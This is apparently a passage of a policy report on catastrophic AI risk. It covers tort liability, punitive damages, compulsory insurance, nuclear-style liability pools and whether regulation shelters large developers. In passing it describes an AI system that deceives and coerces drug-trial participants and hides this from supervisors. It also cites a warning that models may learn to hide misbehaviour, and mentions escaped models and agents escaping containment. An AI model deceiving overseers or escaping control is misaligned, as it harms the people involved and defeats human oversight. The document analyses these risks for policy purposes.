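This problem is worse under strict liability, which makes a developer pay even if it was careful, than under negligence. Suppose the company could spend $1.2 billion on containment that would halve the risk and prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, its expected loss would fall from $1.5 billion to $750 million, so it would save less than it spent and would skip the containment. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the same spending would remove the entire $1.5 billion expected loss and be worthwhile. Negligence has this advantage only if a court would count the containment as part of reasonable care and the containment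 costs less than $1.5 billion.

Some disasters would leave nobody able to sue, or no court able to hear the case, so the developer would pay nothing, whatever it owned. The threat of damages also deters only people who take the prospect of ruin seriously. Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25 percent, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. He builds it anyway, partly because he thinks others would build it less carefully. The chance of bankruptcy adds little deterrence for someone who has accepted a risk of that size.

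### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Weil proposes collecting the money while the company can still pay. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* recommends punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk too large for anyone to insure. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total.

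Although the participants were harmed, everyone else was lucky that such a small incident exposed the system's danger. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so the court would add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

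S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system, so a participant who lost $100,000 out of $10 million has a 1 percent share. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's type of injury tracks the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve these injuries also halve the risk, EP is 1, and if they reduce the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of that measure over all the injuries. The participant with the 1 percent share receives $20 million if their injury tracks the risk as closely as the average injury does, and $5 million if it tracks the risk a quarter as closely.

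The award should also depend on how likely the smaller accident was. If the drug trial had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a lawsuit, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of what Weil intends. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up for the nine times out of ten when nobody sues. The formula gives $20 billion if CT is the harm expected in advance, which would be $1 million. But Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which would make the award too small.

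N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil would have evaluators list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the system was capable of it and the probability that it would do it if it could. The total would be a minimum, because nobody can list every way. The jury would also have to consider only what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or deployed the system.

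Experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, which would make the award in the drug trial either $200 million or $2 billion. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This only partly answers people who prefer regulation, because a regulator can require a sealed test environment after concluding that the risk is large, without choosing between 0.02 and 0.2 percent.

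### Would courts allow it?

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove against a developer whose system misbehaved on its own. State courts or legislatures could drop this requirement, as Weil points out, but they would still be bound by constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy due process. The punitive award in Weil's example is 200 times the ordinary damages.

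He has some support in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that the potential harm it may consider is harm to the plaintiff. Almost everyone a catastrophe would hurt would be outside the lawsuit. A legislature could try to avoid this limit by replacing the award with a fine paid to the state, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

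Plaintiffs would also have to prove that the developer caused their injuries before a jury could consider the larger risk, and some ways of adding to that risk never give anyone a claim. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its training methods. Slower rivals catch up, the leaders speed up and take less care, and one of them has an accident. No court would make the developer that published the details pay, although it contributed to the accident.

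Weil concedes that his plan fails if a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepted that the threat of liability could lead companies to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the underlying danger. The last part of his formula is meant to prevent this by awarding more for injuries that closely track the catastrophic risk. However, METR has warned that a model trained never to misbehave in small ways might have learned only to hide its misbehavior. In that situation, no case would come to court.

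The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of accident Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but suggested that much worse was possible. Yet the award might be modest, because Weil's formula is based only on the risk posed by the models that actually escaped. If the jury decided that those models could not have caused a catastrophe, N would be small, even though the break-in frightened people mainly because of what a more capable swarm might do. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, objects that someone would also have to define a "near miss", either in a statute that would soon be outdated or through years of litigation. Weil prefers legislation, because developers will take precautions only if they expect the penalty.

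### Making developers buy insurance

A company that can go bankrupt has little reason to insure against damage it couldn't pay for. If the $1.5 trillion developer bought full insurance against its $10 trillion accident, 85 percent of the premium would cover losses the company would never have had to pay. This is why some laws make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

Shavell (2005) illustrates the effect with an example in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A person with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm, so his expected liability is $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a fair premium of $5,000. He now bears five times as much of the risk and may decide the activity is not worth it. If the insurer can see how careful he is, he also has more reason to take care. A precaution that reduces the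 chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $100 without insurance and $500 with it.

An insurer of frontier models could charge developers less if they had good containment, send inspectors before a dangerous test and refuse to cover a developer that failed the inspection. Weil wants the required coverage to increase with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer could then deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself. The insurer would in effect be licensing models, and would lose its own money if it did so too easily.

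Shavell found that compulsory insurance can lead a developer to take less care than it would with its own money at stake, if the insurer cannot observe the developer's precautions. The premium then does not depend on how careful the developer is, and the insurer pays for the accident.

Insurers have struggled to judge precautions in a similar field, cybersecurity. Thomas writes that they failed for decades to make their customers safer because the relevant data were secret, hard to interpret and soon out of date. They have done better in recent years by requiring familiar measures, such as prompt software updates. Insurers could similarly require an AI developer to secure its login credentials, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a new model is deceiving its monitors.

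The amount of cover also matters. Requiring a developer worth $1.5 trillion to buy $50 billion of insurance would not put any more money at risk, because the developer could already pay that much itself. The requirement could still help by bringing in an inspector and charging for the risk in advance, but it would not cover the losses above $1.5 trillion that make the company judgment-proof. Covering those would take a policy larger than the company's assets. No insurer could honor one, since all American property and casualty insurers together have a little over $1 trillion of capital. An insurer that sold cover for a $10 trillion disaster could also go bankrupt, so it would have the same reason as the developer to ignore most of the possible loss.

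### What insurers are selling

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude it. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim from any use of AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. Insurers rely on most customers not having an accident at the same time, but thousands of businesses now depend on the same few models.

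Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions to the general liability policies that most companies carry. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* says that the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, and the article describes the rollout so far as limited. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. If they spread, a hospital harmed by a model it had bought might be able to seek compensation only from the developer.

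Frontier developers carry ordinary liability and cyber policies, and insurers are selling them specialty policies for AI risks, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. The report gives no amounts for these policies. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, which is one thirty-thousandth of Anthropic's value. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

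In its registration statement, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic also warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every danger, but insurers agree with this warning. A law requiring very large cover would therefore stop frontier development until somebody offered it. If the law required only what insurers now sell, it would hardly affect the largest companies.

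Small policies could still do some good. Insurers often test a model in simulations before covering it, which gives them information a regulator could use. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, compares this with the fire insurance that rewarded safer buildings in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, so they stand to gain if people believe them. Another supporter at the company asked, in an article for the Institute for Law & AI, whether outside verification might "devolve into box-ticking exercises".

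### How nuclear operators share the bill

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Companies would not build reactors that might bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover a large accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the operators' liability. Operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, about $60 million at the time, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more. In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's promise with payments shared among the reactor owners. It has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065.

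The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, gives the latest figures in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025). The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance, for an average of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident does more damage than that to the public, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in all. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this second layer as self-insurance by the industry, because the operators pay nothing into it until an accident happens. A court can add a 5 percent surcharge of about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total for both layers to roughly $16.3 billion.

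| Damage to the public | Private insurance | Reactor owners together | Owners' share per reactor | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $100 million | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $500 million | About $15.8 billion | About $166 million | About $13.7 billion |

The government does not insure damage above the cap. The act requires Congress to decide whether further relief is needed, so the victims of a very large accident would depend on a future vote.

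The scheme has worked well as compensation, though no accident has yet led to claims large enough to test it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the private coverage then available.

There is less reason to think that it made reactors safer. In the table's $10 billion accident, the owner of a single reactor would pay $100 million, only 1 percent of the damage, although it would also lose an expensive plant. But an owner of 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at someone else's plant, so it has a reason to care how its competitors behave. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up a body to inspect and rate one another's plants, and an insurer has since used the body's ratings in setting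 premiums. However, each reactor's share of the second layer was only $5 million in 1979, so the operators were probably more afraid of losing public permission to run reactors at all. Thomas notes that direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent Three Mile Island.

The cap also subsidizes the operators, because they don't pay for the risk above it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. It is small because very large accidents are unlikely. A similar cap for AI could be worth far more to developers, since nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are.

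Removing the cap would not have solved the problem either. Japanese law placed no limit on the liability of TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant. After the 2011 disaster, the government had to take control of TEPCO and lend it money to compensate victims. The government has estimated the total cost, including work at the plant, at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

Weil opposes copying Price-Anderson for AI. He argues that the law can relieve a reactor's owner of the largest losses because regulators know how to make reactors safe. They do not yet know how to make the most capable AI systems safe, so he wants the developers of those systems to bear all of the risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, views the nuclear example more favorably, arguing that clear liability rules and compulsory insurance can together pay for better risk models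 and safer designs, although they do not replace regulation. Both positions are compatible with the evidence. The useful parts of the act are the compulsory insurance and the shared second layer, and Congress could adopt them for AI without capping liability.

A shared layer would be harder to build with about five frontier developers than with 95 reactors. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each developer would have to promise $3 billion, which the largest could afford. To cover $1 trillion, each would have to promise $200 billion. Some people in the industry have asked for a government backstop instead, according to the Hindustan Times. If developers did not pay for it, taxpayers would bear the risk and developers would have no additional reason to be careful.

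### Bonds, compensation funds and personal liability

A law could require a developer to deposit a bond before training or releasing a dangerous model and return the money later if nothing went wrong. American coal companies post such bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. The money would be available to victims even if the developer collapsed. But a bond cannot exceed what the developer can raise, so it would cover moderate accidents but not the full damage from the largest ones. At an interest rate of 5 percent, tying up $50 billion would also cost $2.5 billion a year.

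An industry fund pays victims when the responsible company cannot, or when nobody can identify it. The American oil spill fund, financed largely by a tax on each barrel, works this way. A similar fund would suit harm from openly available models, because victims often cannot trace the harm to whoever is responsible. But the fund does nothing to prevent accidents unless careful developers pay a lower rate than careless ones.

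Personal liability puts pressure on the people who make the decisions, but an executive's fortune would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay their company about 13 trillion yen, a sum that no individual could have paid. A higher court overturned the ruling in 2025. The threat of prison does not depend on how much an executive owns, and Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem. These penalties would be most useful against deliberate acts, such as concealing a failed safety test, which a prosecutor can prove without knowing how dangerous the model was.

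Companies usually buy insurance for their executives' personal liability, so that liability deters them less. Sacks has suggested using that insurance to enforce the White House accord. If an executive learned of a safety problem through the internal reports the accord requires, the insurer might in some circumstances refuse to pay. This could make executives act on the reports, but it could also make them prefer not to receive any.

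The Common Dreams article, published in October, argued that Anthropic should not sell shares to the public until Congress had created such backstops. It called for a federal license for every frontier developer that offered shares, with insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms" and personal liability that neither the company nor its insurers would be allowed to cover. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. The article argued that the state grants this privilege on the assumption that companies can pay for the harm they do afterward, an assumption that fails for a catastrophe.

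That is a good reason to demand backstops, but it applies equally to a private company, whose shareholders also have limited liability. The sale and the related private placements raised over $100 billion, which gave Anthropic more money to pay victims. The article's political case for acting before the sale is stronger. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel, and a pause would leave it paying for chips that earn less. Once pension funds own the shares, millions of households also have a financial reason to oppose a pause. Anthropic completed the sale in November without any of the proposed backstops in place.

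## Do these rules shelter large developers from competition?

A company can gain from a burdensome rule if the rule burdens its competitors more. Tests, audits and compulsory insurance might therefore keep new companies out and leave existing ones free to charge more and improve less, even though antitrust law stops large developers from arranging such results by contract.

The economist George Stigler developed this suspicion into a theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

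Stigler started from the government's power to coerce. An industry could use that power to obtain a subsidy, but a subsidy attracts new companies, which take a share of it. Established companies therefore prefer a limit on entry. They also lobby more effectively than their customers. If a rule let five companies charge 100 million customers $1 more each, each company would gain $20 million and could pay for lobbyists, while hardly any customer would write to Congress over a dollar.

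One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. AI rules could protect large developers less openly. A new company may need as many compliance staff as a large one but has less revenue to pay them. Standards may suit established companies because those companies' engineers helped write them. If a regulator has to approve each model, it can reject a newcomer's model.

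Regulatory capture theory poorly explains why regulation starts, because industries so often oppose new rules (ProMarket, 2021). Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, which suggests that most of the industry did not see the law as a benefit. But a single company may back a rule that costs its rivals more than it costs the company itself.

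### The case against Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". In August 2026, Sacks called a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the motor vehicle offices where Americans wait in line, and predicted that the queue would slow American developers "horribly" (remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). After Amodei's September essay, Sacks also objected to evaluators who would "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier", according to Townhall.

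Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI to banks and defense ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he called the large companies' plan "a cartel by any other name". Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said the companies were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express.

These critics have interests of their own, since Gomez competes with the companies he criticizes and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* accepts that regulation often helps established companies but argues that Anthropic's long record of worrying about safety shows that it is sincere. Anthropic may well be sincere, but a sincere company can still propose rules that happen to suit it, so the content of the rules is better evidence of whether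 they shelter large developers than anyone's motives are.

### Who would the rules cover?

If Congress required federal approval for models above a certain size, a company whose models stayed below that threshold would need no approval. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gets this backward when it warns that under such a rule "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". The table applies the main thresholds to an imaginary start-up that has no sales, spends $1.2 billion a year on research and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

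| Rule | Computing power | Money | The start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Covered by SB 53, without its heaviest duties |
| H.R. 9917 | More than $100 million of computing | At least $500 million earned from the systems | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heaviest duties for very large developers | Covered |
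| Anthropic's June framework | "Very large" models | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Covered, if the model counts as very large |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | Covered, if it sells the model in Europe |

The companies these rules clearly cover are the ones critics accuse of wanting protection from competition. The Great American AI Act, a bill released in June, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The airline board, by contrast, kept new airlines out of the market.

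The thresholds can still protect large developers from a company that is about to catch up, because that company has to cross the thresholds to compete. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the clearest case, the spending test in Anthropic's framework. The test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything, which is the kind of newcomer that could threaten Anthropic's position. It also makes sense for safety, since a model can escape from a company that has no customers.

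Some capable models already fall below the computing thresholds. One is V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), Ferguson said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. If he is right, more competitors will be able to stay below the thresholds, which would help competition but reduce safety.

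### How much does compliance cost?

Thomas argues that compliance costs "are not a meaningful moat" because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power. He gives no figure for compliance costs, but some bounds can be estimated.

A training run just above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million in chip rental, before salaries, data and failed experiments. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, would take about 70 million hours to reach the threshold, and this estimate assumes a rent of $2 an hour.

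Compliance could cost far less than that or somewhat more, depending on what the law requires. Six embedded evaluators, as many as METR has at Anthropic, would cost $6 million a year at $1 million each, or 0.5 percent of the imaginary start-up's research budget. Anthropic plans to invest far more, $200 million a year, in its arrangement with Accenture. That is about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's reported computing commitments, which average roughly $52 billion a year, and would be a sixth of the start-up's research budget. No current law requires anything so elaborate, but a law modeled on what the richest developers do voluntarily might.

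Published estimates for other AI rules show the same effect of scale. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that its requirements for "high-risk" systems would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4 percent. According to a study for the Commission, a company without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That expense would more than double the costs of a company selling one such system, but a company selling a hundred could easily absorb it.

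A much larger figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, and it does not measure how much a developer would pay for an audit. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

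Delay may hurt a newcomer more than fees do. If a regulator takes 60 days to review the start-up's only model, the company earns nothing and spends nearly $200 million while it waits. An established developer can keep selling its previous model. Sacks's complaint about queues is therefore more convincing than the complaint about paperwork, though a queue would also delay the large developers' new models.

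### What happened to apps and medicines?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, applied to companies of almost every size. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the regulation led about a third of them to leave. The number of new apps fell by half.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising and other technology. Shortly after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers. They mostly kept the biggest ones, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The effect had disappeared overall by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

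These are large effects, and they support Stigler's theory even though the technology companies did not want the regulation. But many apps earn almost nothing, so even a small cost can force them off the market. A company that can spend $140 million on a training run is much less fragile. So the GDPR is better evidence against AI rules with no threshold than against the American proposals.

Drug approval is closer to the licensing systems that Sacks fears. In 1962, Congress began to require proof that a new medicine worked. Sam Peltzman (1973) found that new drugs fell from about 42 a year in the decade before to about 16 a year in the decade after. Drug research also became less productive in Britain over the same period, so the American law probably explains only part of the fall. Some of the missing drugs may also have been useless.

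Neither number shows whether the law favored large companies. Ariel Dora Stern (2017) offers more direct evidence from medical devices. The first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited about 34 percent (7.2 months) longer than the companies that followed, apparently because regulators had not yet decided what to require. If AI testing works similarly, the leading developers will wait longest, because their models will be the first with each new dangerous ability and the tests will be ready by the time later companies need them.

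### Open weights

Any law that required developers to monitor, withdraw or repair a model after release would in effect forbid them to publish its weights, because they would no longer control the copies. A licensing test that required safeguards to survive tampering would have the same effect, because nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that reliably do.

Such rules would help companies that sell access to closed models. Townhall claims that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A 60-day review of every model would leave that gap unchanged, but a ban on open release would end competition from open models, at least those from American developers. The American Conservative suspects that open models are "the real target" of Amodei's proposals.

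There is little evidence for that motive. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google were among the 77 companies, investors and foundations that signed a letter in July defending open models. Signing a letter takes little effort, but it would be odd for a company that wants to outlaw its open competitors to sign one defending them.

Open models are also useful for defense. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face analyzed the July attack with GLM, an open Chinese model, because guardrails kept it from using Anthropic's models. But a model without those guardrails would also help an attacker. To limit that risk, a regulator could have each open model tested with its safeguards removed, and forbid publication only if that version was dangerous. Most open models would pass for now, but more would fail as models improve.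 The rule would then benefit large companies with closed models, even though it was justified. It would also be hard to apply to weights that a Chinese developer had already put online.

### A Wall Street model for AI

The proposal closest to a cartel is an industry body with legal powers, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who must join it and who fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules.

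In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the body would at first examine models that developers volunteered, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers would fund the body, but independent experts would hold most board seats. Start-ups would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI reacted favorably. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was also considering an independent regulator with industry input.

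Thomas would give the developers more control. Each would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and could lend staff to the committees that write the audit rules. Small rule changes would take effect immediately, though the supervising agency could reverse them. The body could set minimum testing periods, require members to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety, and suspend a model that broke the rules. Thomas argues that this would let the rules keep up with the technology, and that the agency could stop members from abusing them.

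Several of these powers are open to the objection that they let developers act as a cartel. Developers who vote on how long everyone must test are also voting on how fast their rivals may release products. Staff on loan could learn about competitors' unreleased models. An independent majority helps less than it seems to, because developers usually share an interest in keeping newcomers out. On a board of five developers and six independent directors, the developers need only one more vote to pass a rule they all want. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reports that Hassabis also thought the body could initiate a coordinated slowdown. If it did, this alternative to a joint slowdown would become one, with government approval.

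An industry body can fail to police its own members, as one did in finance. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Prices moved in eighths at the time, so this habit kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police them. They later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. That body had thousands of members, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, who would find it easier to reach an understanding but would also be easier to watch.

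Exempting start-ups does not fully answer the objection either. The American Conservative notes that during the Depression, the president of General Electric proposed trade associations to keep prices high. His plan covered only companies with at least 50 employees. The National Recovery Administration then let industries write their own codes, with relief from antitrust law, until the Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935.

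Giving the job to a government agency reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The New Republic, which wants AI regulation, calls the federal bank regulators "the poster child for regulatory capture", because bankers persuade them that any strict measure will bring down the financial system. AI companies could similarly argue that strict rules would help China.

### Do lawsuits and insurance hurt small developers more?

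Townhall argues that audits are fixed costs that large companies absorb easily, while liability "scales with what a product does". This is broadly right about damages, because a small developer whose model has few users will harm fewer people and owe less. But legal fees do not track harm as closely, and a start-up may be unable to afford to defend a lawsuit it would win.

Strict liability can also favor small companies for the worse reason that they have less to lose. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that attempts to escape liability for dangerous work increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. A large AI developer might similarly leave its riskiest experiments to a start-up with few assets.

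Compulsory insurance removes that advantage and is probably the hardest of these rules on small developers. Suppose a law requires $1 billion of cover, for which insurers charge $20 million a year. That would be 10 percent of revenue for a developer with $200 million in revenue, and 0.03 percent for one with $65 billion. The large developer might not need to buy insurance if the law accepted its own assets instead.

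Texas adopted a similar rule when it began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds or show that they could pay for environmental damage. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that small producers then extracted less and did less environmental harm, while most large ones carried on as before. The requirement reduced competition from small companies, but some of them had been competitive only because they did not expect to pay for their damage.

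### Reducing the advantage

The simplest protection for newcomers is a high threshold, but it leaves dangerous models from small developers unexamined. A cheap screening test would target dangerous models more precisely. Every developer above a low computing threshold would run a standard set of tests, and only models that showed a dangerous ability would get a full review. The regulator could run the screening free for small companies. However, a quick test might miss abilities that a longer one would find.

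Legislatures can also stop developers from voting on standards while still asking for their advice, though the rules would then change more slowly and might contain technical mistakes. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, draws on the history of finance to reach a similar position, giving industry bodies a narrow role under public oversight. Gomez's own proposal, as The New Republic describes it, keeps independent testing but does not let "a select few companies" define the risks.

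Fees could depend on revenue, so that the largest developers paid for most of the testing. This would not reduce safety as long as the regulator's budget did not shrink when a large developer's revenue fell. Guaranteeing newcomers a place in the testing queue would also help them, but if reviewers are scarce, a harmless model from a start-up could delay the testing of a more dangerous one.

Competition among evaluators needs protection as well. Gomez's main historical example is the SEC's 1975 decision to recognize three credit-rating companies without publishing how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Congress created a formal application process in 2006, and several more companies have since qualified. But the original three still issue well over 90 percent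 of the ratings, so an AI regulator that wants several evaluators to choose from would probably have to give newcomers some of the work.

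## Which instrument suits which danger, and do they need each other?

A rule that works well against one danger may be nearly useless against another. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits with safety rules that apply before any harm occurs, and suggests which dangers each one suits.

Shavell first asks who knows more about the risk. If a company understands its own precautions better than any official does, that favors liability, which lets the company choose among them. He then asks whether the company could pay for the harm, since liability deters too little when damages could exceed the company's assets. Third, he asks whether anyone would actually sue. Victims may not bother if each has lost only a little, and they may be unable to if the harm appears years later or nobody knows who caused it. Finally, he compares administrative costs.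 A regulator has to pay inspectors even if nothing goes wrong, whereas courts spend money only after an accident. Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative costs usually favor liability, while companies' inability to pay and victims' inability to sue favor regulation.

Lawsuits are expensive once they begin, though. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that only about half of the money from tort litigation reaches victims, compared with 85 percent from the federal program for people injured by vaccines. Suppose developers test 20 frontier models a year at $5 million each, for a total of $100 million. If they also paid out $200 million in lawsuits that year, fees and overhead would take about as much as the testing. Liability therefore costs less than testing in years with few claims, but can cost more after a single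 large accident.

### Four dangers compared

The table applies Shavell's tests to four dangers. The entries are judgments, because nobody has measured most of these things.

| Danger | Who knows more? | Could the developer pay? | Would anyone sue? | Administrative costs | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model in a cyberattack | Developer, about the model and its users | Usually | Sometimes, if records connect the model to the attack | Attacks vary too much for a rule about each kind | Liability, plus a duty to keep records |
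| A model helps someone build a biological weapon | Government about weapons, developer about the model | Not after an epidemic | Probably not, since tracing the help would be hard | Low, with few models and a narrow set of tests | Testing before release, plus rules on securing weights |
| An agent escapes during internal testing | Developer, by a wide margin | So far, yes | Yes, if the victim notices | Moderate, since inspectors would visit few companies | Liability and a containment rule together |
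| People gradually lose control of AI systems | Nobody yet | No | No, without a particular injury to sue over | High, because supervision has to be continuous | Embedded evaluators and required human approval, though neither fits well |

The victim of a cyberattack has a better chance of proving that a model mattered if they have logs of what each user asked it to do. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep these logs, and a conduct rule requiring this would cost little and make liability work better. The rule would not help with models whose weights are published. An attack on a power grid, unlike the theft of a hospital's files, could cause damage that exceeds the developer's assets, so a legislature worried about power grids would also want models tested for hacking ability before release.

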